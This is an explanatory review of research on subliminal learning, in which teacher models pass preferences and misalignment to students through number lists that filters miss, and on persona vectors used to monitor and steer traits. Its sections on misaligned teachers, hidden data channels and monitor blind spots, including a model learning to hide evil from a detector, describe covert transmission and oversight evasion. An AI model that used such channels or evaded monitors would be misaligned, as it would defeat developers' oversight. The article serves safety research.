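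The researchers told the owl teacher in its prompt that it loved owls, thought about them all the time and should let this love show in its answers. They then asked it to continue short lists of numbers. *Subliminal Learning Happens at Every Rank, Given the Right Learning Rate and Enough Data* (Feng, 2026) reproduces a typical request, which lists 796, 689 and 494 and asks for only up to ten more numbers of at most three digits each. The researchers collected 30,000 answers from each teacher and threw away the 23% to 38% that broke the format. They then picked 10,000 of the rest at random, so that every student had the same amount of training data.

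The student never received the owl prompt. After training, it answered 50 differently worded questions asking for its favorite animal in one word.

The two baselines were GPT-4.1 nano with no extra training and a student trained on numbers that GPT-4.1 nano had written without any animal prompt. The second matters more, because fine-tuning a chatbot on thousands of number lists might change its answers in odd ways even if the teacher has no preference for owls. The main result, more than 60% against 12%, is a comparison with these control students. (Nature Asia calls the model GPT-4.1, but the main experiment used the much smaller nano version.) The effect also appeared when the team fine-tuned the teacher to have its preference instead of prompting it, and when the teacher wrote code instead of numbers.

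Results on open-weight models were less consistent, and with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct only some animals transferred. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) counts four in the original paper: cat, penguin, panda and phoenix. *It's Owl in the Numbers* (Zur, Loftus and colleagues, 2025) counts seven out of 18 in the same paper, presumably because it uses a looser criterion for success. The 60% figure comes from the experiment where the effect was strong. By either count, a reader who tried a random animal on Qwen would more likely see no effect.

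A student might also have learned only to produce the word "owl" more often, without acquiring a preference for owls. Later experiments make this less likely. Feng asked students of an owl-loving teacher for a short story without specifying a subject, and owls appeared in the stories. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found that students' probability of producing the animal's name increased much less after arithmetic or general-knowledge prompts, where the name would make no sense, than after questions about preferences.

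### Misaligned teachers

The team tested misaligned teachers in two versions of the experiment. In the number version, the filter removed 666 and 911, according to Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning*, but the students still gave unethical and dangerous answers more often.

The other version used the teacher's reasoning on math problems. This is closer to normal practice, because developers often train models on this kind of reasoning and keep only the solutions that reach the right answer. Students trained on reasoning from aligned teachers did not become misaligned. Those controls matter because any fine-tuning can weaken a model's good behavior.

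If only the reasoning experiment had worked, imperfect filtering would have been the natural explanation, because a filter can miss a bad attitude expressed in ordinary English, for instance through a slightly callous choice of words. The number experiment makes that explanation less likely, since a list of three-digit numbers offers very few ways to express such an attitude.

Not every trait transferred. The team tried to pass on a tendency to seek wealth, and could not.

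### Searching the numbers for owls

Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, told Scientific American that the results might come from references to the trait that the researchers' filters had not fully removed. Cloud replied that neither the student nor the teacher can tell which numbers go with which trait; even the teacher, which wrote them, does no better than chance.

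Cloud and colleagues had looked for such references in three ways. They read many examples and saw no sign of a trait. They prompted language models to classify the data, but the models could not do so reliably. They also tried in-context learning, putting the number sequences into a model's prompt as examples instead of training on them. The numbers affected the model only when training on them changed its weights. If they had meant "owl" to the model in any ordinary sense, it should have been able to pick this up by reading them.

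Cloud's reply does not fully answer Hickok. Suppose a teacher model that loves cats writes slightly more nines than usual because cats supposedly have nine lives. The link would be meaningful, but a model shown a page of numbers could easily miss a 1% excess of nines, while a student trained on 10,000 examples might still pick it up.

The datasets did contain traces that a suitable method can find. Zur and colleagues prompted Qwen to love a given animal, asked for its favorite, and looked at which numbers had become slightly more probable as answers. They then counted these numbers in the datasets from the original experiments. For most animals, the associated numbers were more common in that animal's dataset than in the others. This difference was often enough to identify the animal, but the method failed for some, such as elephants. The method requires access to the model's probabilities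 and a list of animals to check. The result gives little support to Hickok's objection, because no human reviewer would have thought to delete 087 as a reference to owls.

### Teachers and students built on different models

The better answer to Hickok comes from testing a student built on a different base model from the teacher's. Any capable language model should have learned the associations that are common in human writing, like the one between cats and nine. If the numbers carried such associations, this student would pick up the preference too.

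Students built on a different model from the teacher mostly did not acquire its trait. Differences in tokenization cannot explain all of these failures, because transfer also failed among GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano, which all tokenize numbers the same way. They might explain the failure between GPT-4.1 nano and Qwen2.5, since Qwen splits numbers into single digits while OpenAI's models can treat a three-digit number as one token. The one exception was transfer between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which probably share a checkpoint. This is persuasive evidence for the team's explanation, which requires a shared checkpoint, because an explanation based on meaning gives no reason for this pair to differ from the others.

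These tests were fairly small, with at least five runs per combination and a different animal in each run, so they could rule out a large effect much more reliably than a small one.

### The theorem

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain why the subject of the training data can be irrelevant. If a student starts from the same weights as its teacher and takes one small enough training step to imitate the teacher's outputs, it cannot move away from the teacher, whatever the inputs are.

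Let $\theta_0$ be the weights that both models start from, and $f(x;\theta)$ the network's outputs for an input $x$. Creating the teacher moves the weights a small distance $\varepsilon$ in some direction $\Delta$, to $\theta_0 + \varepsilon\Delta$. Let $J$ be the Jacobian of the outputs at $\theta_0$, a table of how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly. It depends on $x$. For small $\varepsilon$, the teacher's outputs are

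$$f(x;\theta_0+\varepsilon\Delta) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + \varepsilon J\Delta$$

The student tries to reduce the average squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's:

$$L(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x;\theta) - f(x;\theta_0+\varepsilon\Delta)\rVert^2$$

At the start, the gradient of this loss is approximately $-\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}[J^\top J]\Delta$. Gradient descent steps in the opposite direction, with a size set by the learning rate $\eta$, so the student's weights change by

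$$\Delta_S = \eta\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}[J^\top J]\,\Delta$$

To see whether this step goes the teacher's way, take its inner product with $\Delta$:

$$\Delta \cdot \Delta_S = \eta\varepsilon\,\Delta^\top\mathbb{E}[J^\top J]\,\Delta = \eta\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \geq 0$$

The right-hand side is an average of squared lengths, so it is never negative. It is zero only if $J\Delta = 0$ for every training input, meaning that the change that gave the teacher its trait did not affect its answers to those inputs.

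Suppose the teacher got its trait from a small gradient step on an "owl loss", which is low when a model says it likes owls. Then $\Delta$ points in the direction in which the owl loss falls fastest. The student's step changes its own owl loss by about $-\Delta\cdot\Delta_S$, which cannot be positive. The argument holds even if $x$ has nothing to do with owls.

For example, a network with two weights, $a$ and $b$, both starting at 0, could have an owl score of $a + 2b$ and a number score of $3a + b$. The owl score rises fastest in the direction $\Delta = (1, 2)$, so the teacher's weights move in that direction. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, they become (0.1, 0.2). This raises the owl score to 0.5 and, as a side effect, raises the number score to 0.5 too.

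The student sees only the number score. Its own is 0, so it is off by 0.5. The number score depends on the weights through $J = (3, 1)$, and a step with $\eta = 0.1$ changes them by

$$0.1 \times 0.5 \times (3, 1) = (0.15, 0.05)$$

The student's owl score is now $0.15 + 2 \times 0.05 = 0.25$, half the teacher's, although owls never came up in its training. The formula gives the same number for the inner product, $0.1 \times 0.1 \times 5^2 = 0.25$.

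If the student instead had a different base model, with the same number score $3a + b$ but an owl score of $a - 4b$, the same training step would *lower* its owl score to $-0.05$. The proof depends on teacher and student having the same Jacobian, because that makes the inner product a square. With different Jacobians, the inner product can have either sign.

### Why the theorem does not predict 60%

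The theorem is about the direction of one small step, and it allows the effect to be zero or tiny. In the example, a number score of $3a - b$ would raise the student's owl score by only 0.01, and a number score of $2a - b$ would not raise it at all. A real model has billions of weights, and two directions in such a large space can easily be almost perpendicular. The theorem alone therefore gave no reason to expect that owl numbers would produce a large preference for owls.

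More steps don't necessarily help. In the first version of the example, a single step brings the student's number score to 0.5, matching the teacher's. Further training on the numbers then changes nothing, so the student's owl score stays at half the teacher's. In a real network, the Jacobian also changes as the weights do, so the calculation at $\theta_0$ may no longer apply after thousands of steps.

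The language-model experiments also differ from the theorem's setting. The students learned from filtered samples of numbers rather than from the teacher's full set of probabilities. In the main experiment, the teacher's preference came from a prompt, not from a change to its weights. The steering-vector account by Blank and colleagues partly addresses this last difference. If the prompt acts like a steering vector, it also acts like a change of weights, because adding a fixed vector to the activations has the same effect as changing a constant term in the network.

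### Learning digits from noise

The team also showed the effect in a much smaller network, using MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 images of handwritten digits. In this experiment, they could give the student data with no meaning at all.

In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) run their own version of the experiment with a network that takes in the 784 pixels of an image, passes them through two hidden layers of 256 units each, and produces 13 outputs. Ten are scores for the digits 0 to 9, and the other three are auxiliary outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learns to classify real digits. This training doesn't target its auxiliary outputs, but they change because they depend on the same hidden layers. The student starts from the same initial weights as the teacher and learns to match the teacher's three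 auxiliary outputs, using only images of random noise.

The student is then tested on real digits, although its training included no digits, no labels and none of the teacher's ten digit scores. Guessing would give about 10% accuracy, and the student consistently does much better, according to *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026).

This extends a 2015 result by Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, who showed that a student could learn to recognize 3s without seeing any, by imitating the teacher's scores on other digits. But a teacher's scores for an 8 include how much it resembles a 3, so that student still got information about 3s. In the subliminal learning experiment, the student imitates meaningless outputs on noise images, so it doesn't get this kind of information.

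Kitkana and Arora followed the gradients throughout training and found that the student's updates kept pointing in a direction that improved its digit recognition. So the theorem's conclusion holds well beyond the first step, at least in this network. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* takes a related approach, deriving how each update on noise changes the student's prediction for a real digit.

The student can learn without sharing the teacher's entire starting point. In *Learning Through Noise*, Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026) randomized different parts of the student before training. When they randomized the hidden layers, the student learned less efficiently, but it still learned if it had enough auxiliary outputs. A student with a different type of network also learned. When they randomized the connections to the digit scores, however, accuracy stayed at chance.

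Their explanation is that the auxiliary outputs are a fixed, random summary of the teacher's hidden layers. A student that matches the summary on enough different inputs has to develop similar hidden layers, whatever its starting weights. It also needs connections like the teacher's from those hidden layers to the digit scores, but it cannot learn these because its training never involves the digit scores. Accuracy also depends heavily on the number of noise images. With a single auxiliary output and very many images, it reached about 83%. With only 1,000 images per pass through the data, it leveled off at about 29%, however many auxiliary outputs the network had.

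### What changed in the *Nature* version

In their 2025 abstract (reproduced in Language Log's *Like learning physics by watching Einstein do yoga*), Cloud and colleagues reported no effect when the teacher and student had different base models. In the *Nature* abstract, they write that the effect requires the same "(or behaviourally matched)" base models.

The education site DAIR.AI lists what was new in the journal version, including replications on Google's Gemma models and MNIST experiments in which a trait passed between networks with different initial weights. The MNIST result is consistent with the new wording in the abstract and with the description by Brockers and colleagues, who say that the original team got transfer between different networks only after first training the student to copy the teacher's behavior. If they are right, the new experiments showed that similar behavior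 can replace identical initial weights, a case the theorem does not cover, but not that a trait can pass between any two networks.

DAIR.AI also wrongly presents the transmission of misalignment through reasoning as new, since the team's July 2025 summary already included it. Transmission of misalignment through code may have been new. The *Nature* paper adds a ninth author, Sören Mindermann, to the 2025 list.

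### Which tokens carry the trait, and how

Zur and colleagues proposed one of the first explanations, which they call token entanglement. A token is a unit of text that a model reads or writes, such as a short word or a number. A model has tens of thousands of tokens but computes their probabilities from only a few thousand activations, so it cannot adjust each probability independently. Raising the probability of "owl" also slightly raises the probability of some unrelated tokens, such as "087". The owl teacher therefore writes "087" slightly more often than it otherwise would, and when the student learns to do the same, its probability of writing "owl" also rises.

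They tested this without any training. When they told Qwen that it loved the number 23, the probability that it would name the cat as its favorite animal rose from 1% to 90%. The prompt declared love for one carefully chosen number, a much more concentrated signal than a list of ordinary samples, which may explain why it worked when in-context learning had failed. In a second test, they stopped a GPT-4.1 nano teacher from writing improbable tokens, which should include most of the entangled numbers. The student's rate of choosing owls fell from 60% to about 28%, so improbable tokens seem to account for part of the effect.

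Entanglement is probably not the main mechanism. In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2026) still got transfer after removing entangled tokens from training. They traced most of the effect to what they call divergence tokens, the places in a sequence where teachers with different favorites would write different next numbers. These make up roughly 5% to 18% of the tokens, and leaving them out of training mostly removed the effect. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, from June 2026, reports that entanglement contributes to the transfer of preferences through numbers but does not dominate.

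Divergence tokens show where the signal is, but they don't explain how training on a few unusual numbers gives a student a preference for owls. The steering-vector account offers an explanation and also predicts which traits will transfer. Blank and colleagues tested 16 animals and found that the preferences steering could induce in Qwen were generally the ones students acquired. Neither steering nor training on the numbers produced a preference for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs.

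In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) tested whether the link between owls and particular numbers is meaningful or accidental. They added random noise to the weights of a small Gemma model and of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, as much as each could tolerate while still following instructions, and used the same noisy copy as teacher and student. If the link depended on real associations, the noise should have obscured some of them and weakened transfer. If it depended on accidental connections in the weights, the noise should have added more of them and strengthened transfer. Transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama.

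This is good evidence against Hickok's explanation, at least for these models. But Hadley and Gultepe don't claim that accidental connections are the only cause, and noise may also make a model easier to change by fine-tuning in general.

Hadley and Gultepe's results also complicate the steering-vector account. When they used steering to give the teacher a preference, the student learned a close copy of the steering vector. When they used a prompt instead, they found no such copy, even though the student's preference was at least as strong. Blank and colleagues did find a matching vector with prompted teachers. The results may differ because Blank and colleagues compared the student with the shift that the prompt itself had caused, whereas Hadley and Gultepe used a vector computed from requests such as "Tell me about cats".

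### A dispute over training settings

Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. They often fine-tune open-weight models with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. A setting called the rank determines how many weights are added.

Nief and colleagues argued that subliminal learning is a by-product of this method. In their experiments with Qwen, cat preferences transferred best at rank 8 and eagle preferences at rank 64, and the effect vanished when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended heavily on context. Qwen normally runs with a short default prompt containing its name and maker. At rank 32, a student trained with this prompt on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers. When the researchers removed the prompt for the test, the rate was 12.9%, not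 far above the untrained model's 8.9%.

Feng found that much of the dependence on rank came from using the same learning rate for every rank. With a suitable learning rate for each rank and more data, the trait transferred at every rank. It also transferred when Feng trained all the weights, though this took up to a million examples. The examples had to be different from one another, as forty passes through 10,000 examples transferred the trait less than two passes through 25,800. Tang and colleagues have since produced the effect in another family of models while training all the weights, so LoRA isn't necessary.

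Nief and colleagues' finding about context holds in these experiments, and it limits the practical danger. Small differences in procedure also seem to determine whether the effect appears at all. Nief and colleagues found no transfer in Llama 3.1, while in Hadley and Gultepe's experiments Llama students chose the teacher's animal almost every time. Outsiders can't check the settings behind the original GPT results because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

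### Transfer between unrelated models

Tang and colleagues carried out the most thorough study of whether teacher and student need a common origin. They used Pythia, a family of small open models with several versions trained from different initial weights or on the same data in a different order. This let them change one factor at a time, which nobody could do with OpenAI's models. They did thousands of training runs and counted how many students assigned the teacher's animal a higher probability than every control student did.

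| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Pythia, same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different initial weights and training text | 37% | 2.5 |

The trait also passed between Pythia and OLMo, another family of open models, and between Pythia models of different sizes, so a shared origin isn't strictly necessary. But in Pythia, a shared origin makes an enormous difference. The original cross-model tests had only a handful of runs and would have missed a typical gain of 0.8 points, so the two sets of results don't really conflict. The 2025 summary's statement that the effect "only occurs" with a shared base model was too strong.

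Two things limit how far these results extend. First, the models had no chat training and were tiny by current standards, most with 160 million weights. Second, the strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after the students had trained for so long that their general language ability had begun to decline.

Tang and colleagues also found that passing on a trait and acquiring one are separate abilities that develop at different times. They tested copies of Pythia saved at many points during pre-training as both teachers and students. A copy from about 60% of the way through taught later copies fairly well but learned poorly from all of them. A failed transfer may therefore be due to the teacher, the student or both, and swapping their roles can give a very different result.

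In their last experiment, they measured how often each number came first in the biased teacher's answers, then built artificial sequences by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies, so the order carried no information. These sequences still produced 40% to 92% of the original effect in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. When Cloud and colleagues shuffled the numbers across GPT-4.1 nano's answers, most of the effect disappeared. So in some small models a good part of the signal is a preference for certain numbers, which counting them could reveal, while in GPT-4.1 nano it depends on how the numbers are arranged.

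Transfer between unrelated models also reopens Hickok's question slightly. If a preference can pass from Pythia to OLMo, some of the signal is not specific to one set of weights. Part of it might be an association both models learned from similar text. Tang and colleagues did not test this.

### More complex traits and better filters

According to Nature Asia, the researchers who published in *Nature* acknowledged that favorite animals and trees are very simple traits. *Beyond Owls*, from October 2026, reports experiments with more demanding ones, including skills. One teacher had learned to count letters. Its students' accuracy rose from 27.3% to as much as 59.8% after training on unrelated data, whereas the best steering vector reached only 48.8%. A single vector therefore doesn't explain everything a student can acquire. Another teacher had learned to reproduce the outputs of a small,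 randomly generated neural network. Its students improved significantly only when they trained on the teacher's full probabilities, and even then they didn't match the teacher.

Schrodi and colleagues found that rewording the prompts usually suppressed transfer, as did mixing data from several teachers. Removing the responsible data is harder. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* tested methods that estimate how much each training example contributed to a behavior. In some cases, deleting as little as 10% of the examples removed much of the effect, but the methods did not work consistently across animals and models. Deleting divergence tokens worked best, but to find them, a developer has to compare the teacher with versions that have other traits and must already know which trait to look for.

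## Persona vectors: the method and its tests

A persona vector also starts from a trait that somebody has named. The persona vectors team automated almost everything after that.

### From a definition to a direction

*Toward Steering LLM Personality* describes most of the procedure, and a blogger's *Literature Review* of the paper adds the number of prompts and the cutoff for scores. For the trait "evil", the steps are:

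1. A researcher enters the word "evil" and a description, such as actively seeking to harm and manipulate others.
2. Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes five pairs of opposing system prompts, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before the user's first message. One pair might be "You are an evil AI" and "You are a helpful AI". Claude also writes 40 neutral questions, such as how people should treat animals. Some are for computing the vector and the rest for testing it.
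3. The model under study answers each question ten times under each prompt.
4. GPT-4.1-mini scores every answer from 0 to 100 for evil. The researchers keep answers to the evil prompts that score above 50 and answers to the opposing prompts that score below 50.
5. They average the model's activations over all the tokens of the answers in each group, and subtract one average from the other.

The persona vector is therefore

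$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{trait}} - \bar{h}_{\text{other}}$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation at one layer. The team computed a vector for every layer and chose the layer where steering had the clearest effect.

Only the models under study, Qwen and Llama, had to be open-weight. Claude and GPT-4.1-mini just wrote and graded text, so the team could use them through their public interfaces. If 20 of the 40 questions were used to compute the vector, each side of the comparison had 1,000 answers before filtering.

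Both groups answer the same questions, so subtraction removes most of what comes from the topic or the language. But if the evil answers also differ in other ways, such as being shorter or more dramatic, some of that difference ends up in $v$. Steering the model on new questions helps check that $v$ contains more than these differences.

### Measuring a trait before the reply

To monitor a model, researchers project its activations $h$ onto the persona vector:

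$$p = \frac{h \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

Suppose a model has two activations, which average (4, 5) over evil answers and (1, 1) over other answers. Then $v = (4, 5) - (1, 1) = (3, 4)$, which has length 5. The projection onto $v$ is $(12 + 20)/5 = 6.4$ for the evil average and $(3 + 4)/5 = 1.4$ for the other average. If a new prompt produces activations of (2, 3), their projection is $(6 + 12)/5 = 3.6$, a little under halfway from the other average to the evil one.

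Activations of (6, 0) would also give 3.6. The two states are far apart, but they differ only at right angles to $v$, which the projection does not measure. A monitor built on one persona vector also misses changes at right angles to that vector.

The team took this measurement at the last token of the prompt. They used system prompts that ranged from discouraging a trait to encouraging it, and compared the projections with the scores of the replies. The correlations were between 0.75 and 0.83, according to *Interesting links, papers, and tiny thoughts* (2025), a set of reading notes on Maggie Appleton's website. These correlations are strong, but some of the prompts practically ordered the model to be evil, and detecting a slow drift in an ordinary conversation is probably harder.

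Steering replaces $h$ with $h + \alpha v$, where the coefficient $\alpha$ sets the strength. In the example, $\alpha = 0.5$ adds (1.5, 2) and raises the projection by 2.5.

### Why adding a trait during training can keep it out

Preventative steering uses the same formula during fine-tuning. The researchers add the evil vector while the model trains on evil data, then remove it before anyone uses the model. A model with one adjustable number explains how this works better than Anthropic's comparison to a vaccine.

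Let $w$ be that number, the model's own level of evil, which starts at 0. Suppose the training data fits best at level 1, and let $s$ be the shift that the researchers add during training. The loss is

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(w + s - 1)^2$$

and gradient descent pushes $w$ by an amount proportional to

$$-\frac{dL}{dw} = 1 - w - s$$

Without steering, $s = 0$ and the push starts at 1, so $w$ rises to 1 and the model becomes evil. With $s = 1$, the model already fits the data, so the push is zero from the start and $w$ stays at 0. Once the researchers remove the shift, the model is no more evil than it was before training.

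With a larger shift, training pushes $w$ in the opposite direction. If $s = 2$, $w$ falls to $-1$. If a model is already evil, with $w = 1$, training it on the same evil data with $s = 1$ brings $w$ back to 0.

Real models behave somewhat like this. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, studied preventative steering at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and at MATS. They measured the direction in which training pushed Qwen's activations, using the cosine

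$$C = \cos\left(-\frac{\partial L}{\partial h},\, v\right)$$

On evil training examples, $C$ was slightly positive, so training pushed the model toward evil. When the researchers added the evil vector, $C$ turned negative. The sign also flipped for the other five traits they tried in Qwen and for evil in three other models. Steering could also undo a trait the model already had. When they trained an already very evil Qwen model further on evil data, its evil score ended up 61 points lower with steering than without, on a 100-point scale.

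The vector has to be roughly the right one. With a random vector of the same length, the model still learned 98% of the evil it would have learned without a vector, and with a sycophancy vector it learned 95%. So the model is not just learning to be evil whenever its activations contain something odd.

The one-number model is only part of the explanation. When Grant and colleagues deleted the part of the gradient along the evil vector, steering still protected the model, but less well. Some of the remaining evil behavior also depended on context, and mostly disappeared when they tested the model with a different system prompt from the one used in training.

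### The team's own tests

The persona vectors team first tried letting a model acquire the bad trait during fine-tuning, then subtracting the trait's vector whenever the model was in use. In models fine-tuned on flawed answers to math problems and on similar datasets, this weakened the trait but also lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects. Preventative steering also limited the trait, with little or no loss on MMLU. One likely reason is that it alters the model's activations only during training, so the model runs normally when it answers questions afterward.

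MMLU mostly tests what a model knew before fine-tuning, so it can't show whether steering stops a model from learning what its developer wants to teach it. In *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, Chen and Arditi (2025) tested this by training Qwen on 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff, each rephrased as 20 short conversations. They expected this training to increase hallucination, because a true fact the model has never seen looks to it much like an invented one.

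Qwen's accuracy on questions about the new facts was about 6% before training and 93% after ordinary fine-tuning. When the researchers steered just enough to bring hallucination back to its original level, steering after training cut accuracy to 37%, while preventative steering left it at 79%. They call the side effect of preventative steering minor, which is fair by comparison, but the model still lost about a sixth of what it would otherwise have learned.

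A reader of the team's summary asked how preventative steering would affect a model trained on data without flaws. The team had tested this with correct medical advice, using an evil vector strong enough to prevent all the evil behavior that training on one of the flawed datasets would otherwise cause.

| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | MMLU score |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 72.4 |
| Fine-tuned on correct medical advice, no steering | 68.8 |
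| Fine-tuned on correct medical advice, with steering | 72.3 |

The steered model kept more of its general knowledge than the unsteered one. Both learned the medicine equally well, with the rate of medical mistakes falling from 12% to 4%. The team described these experiments as preliminary. In their follow-up, Chen and Arditi again found almost no effect on MMLU when they trained on clean data, while sycophancy and hallucination fell to about zero. The one-number model predicts this, because a shift that isn't needed to fit the data pushes the trait below its starting point.

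### Screening the data first

A developer may prefer not to train on the bad data at all. The team's measure for this is the projection difference. For each prompt $x_i$ in a dataset, they compare the dataset's response $y_i$ with the response $y_i'$ that the model would give by itself:

$$\Delta P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\big(h(x_i, y_i) - h(x_i, y_i')\big)\cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

Using $v = (3, 4)$ again, suppose the dataset's response has average activations of (3, 4), which give a projection of 5, and the model's own response has (1, 2), which give a projection of 2.2. The difference is 2.8, so training on this example would pull the model toward evil. The comparison matters because some prompts give high projections whatever the response. For example, a request for a villain's speech might do so even when the dataset's answer is what the model would have written anyway.

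The projection difference predicted fairly well which of the team's fine-tuning datasets would produce which traits. The team had built many of those datasets to induce bad behavior, so they also tested the measure on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a million real conversations with chatbots. They fine-tuned models on the samples with the highest projection difference for a trait, the samples with the lowest, and random samples. Models trained on the highest samples showed more of the trait than those trained on random samples, and models trained on the lowest usually showed less.

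This held even after a language model had removed the samples that openly displayed the trait, so the vectors detected something a reader could miss. Requests for romantic or sexual roleplay scored high for sycophancy. Answers to vague questions scored high for hallucination, presumably because a model that answers without asking what the user meant has to make something up.

VentureBeat's *New persona vectors from Anthropic* recommended screening to companies that fine-tune on data written by other models, because that data might carry hidden traits. Subliminal learning is an example of that risk, but the LMSYS test used ordinary conversations, so it is only weak evidence that screening would flag a list of numbers from a teacher model with a preference for owls.

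### Preventative steering in other hands

In the best independent comparison, *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025), Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues in Bonn fine-tuned Qwen on insecure code and on bad legal, medical and security advice. Preventative steering with an evil vector reduced emergent misalignment by 96.6% on average, and computing the vector took less than an hour on one graphics processor. After training on bad medical advice, for example, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 19.75% of the time without steering and 0.17% with it.

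Steering also made the model worse at learning the narrow task. On legal questions, the rate of bad advice fell from 22.7% to 3.9%. The researchers were using this rate to check whether a customer's fine-tuning would still have its intended effect. They found no such loss on harmless tasks. Qwen learned arithmetic with redefined symbols about as well as before, and its score on questions in Faroese rose from 41.6% to 48.8%.

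Grant and colleagues found a different drawback: steering also suppressed a harmless trait in the training data. They wrote their evil training data entirely in capital letters and checked whether a steered model could learn the capitals without the evil. Without steering, the model wrote 99.4% in capitals and scored 91.9 for evil. With moderate steering, evil fell to 37.5, but capitals also fell to 50.8%. Stronger steering prevented the model from learning nearly all of the evil, but also most of the capitals.

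These experiments suggest that steering interferes most when the wanted lesson and the unwanted trait appear in the same examples or look similar to the model. The capitals appeared only in evil answers. New facts resemble hallucinations, and the model lost some of them. Faroese, by contrast, is unrelated to evil, and the model learned it well.

The method failed when Kaczér and colleagues tested it in reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised a small Qwen model's accuracy on math problems from 66% to 91%. With a weak evil vector added, accuracy stayed at 66%, and with a stronger one it fell to 38%. This is probably because in fine-tuning the model only has to imitate answers that someone else wrote, whereas in reinforcement learning it has to solve the problems itself while the vector distorts its activations. The experiment was small, but developers rely heavily on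 reinforcement learning, so the result could rule out the method for much of the training where they might want it. Inoculation prompting, which adds a written instruction to be evil instead of a vector, did no harm in the same experiment.

For fine-tuning, the Bonn team preferred a simpler remedy. They mixed 5% ordinary conversations into the training data, choosing ones that an aligned model found much more predictable than a misaligned model did. This reduced emergent misalignment by 94.3% and let the model learn the narrow task.

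In November 2026, Tang, Murillo and colleagues tested whether a model still refuses harmful requests, which MMLU doesn't cover, in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*. They used sycophancy and hallucination vectors on the two original models and on a Qwen model twice as large. MMLU scores barely changed, but refusal rates did. When fine-tuned on hallucination data, the smaller Qwen complied with 72.3% of a standard set of harmful requests without steering and 4.4% with the strongest steering.

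The side effect was welcome here, but it was much larger than the intended effect. The same model still scored 77.3 out of 100 for hallucination. Sycophancy vectors changed refusals only a little, sometimes for the worse. With Llama, for example, compliance with the same requests rose from 8.2% to 11.9%.

The high hallucination scores seem to conflict with the follow-up by Chen and Arditi, who had brought hallucination back to normal. But the two experiments used different training data, and Chen and Arditi steered every layer of the model, while Tang, Murillo and colleagues steered only one. The audit used a single run for each setting, so its smaller differences could be due to chance.

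### Doubts about training with a bad trait

Some researchers had doubts about deliberately giving a model a bad trait during training. NBC News quoted one of them, Changlin Li of the AI Safety Awareness Project, in *Scientists want to prevent AI from going rogue*. Lindsey answered that the method is like giving a model a fish instead of teaching it to fish, a comparison the agency Winsome Marketing repeats in a blog post. An outside force supplies the bad behavior, so the model never has to learn it, and the researchers remove that force before release.

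Hacker News commenter ctoth raised a more technical objection, asking whether preventative steering breaks a rule that many safety researchers follow. The rule is to keep tools for reading a model's internal state out of its training. If training penalizes a model whenever a detector finds evil, the model may learn to be evil in ways the detector misses instead of becoming less evil.

Another commenter replied that preventative steering contains no such penalty. The team computes the vector beforehand, keeps it fixed and adds it, so training doesn't reward the model for moving evil to where the vector can't detect it. The commenter added that when the team tried penalizing the projection directly, the model did shift the trait elsewhere.

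This is a good answer to the objection. The tests of preventative steering also support it, because they scored what the models wrote. A model that was still evil in a way the vector didn't detect would still have given evil answers. The scores can't rule out bad behavior on untested questions, though. It would also be useful to know whether a persona vector still monitors a model accurately after the model has trained with it.

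### What a persona vector can miss

The original experiments used two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, which were small even in 2025. The team focused on three traits, evil, sycophancy and hallucination, and also ran some tests on politeness, apathy, humor and optimism.

GPT-4.1-mini selected the answers used to build the vectors and also graded the results. If it rates blunt answers as evil, the vector will partly measure bluntness, and the grades will make the vector look accurate. Grant and colleagues checked their own conclusions with a second judge, Llama-3.3-70B, and the conclusions held. This makes the problem less worrying, although both models could make the same error.

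*Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* (2026) reports that a model encodes the same trait, such as assertiveness, differently depending on the character it is playing. A vector computed from the normal assistant may therefore give worse readings when they matter most, after the model has slipped into another role.

The need to name a trait in advance is harder to avoid. A developer who tracks only evil, sycophancy and hallucination will not notice a different bad trait. *Persona cartography* proposes a way to search for traits nobody has defined, since language models might have odd ones with no human equivalent.

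### The Assistant Axis

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, January 2026) takes a different approach, measuring how far a model has moved from its normal character in any direction. The team, with Lindsey again a senior author, used similar methods to compute vectors for 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost. The models were Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, several times larger than those in the persona vectors paper. For each role, a model answered 240 questions under each of five prompts, giving 1,200 answers.

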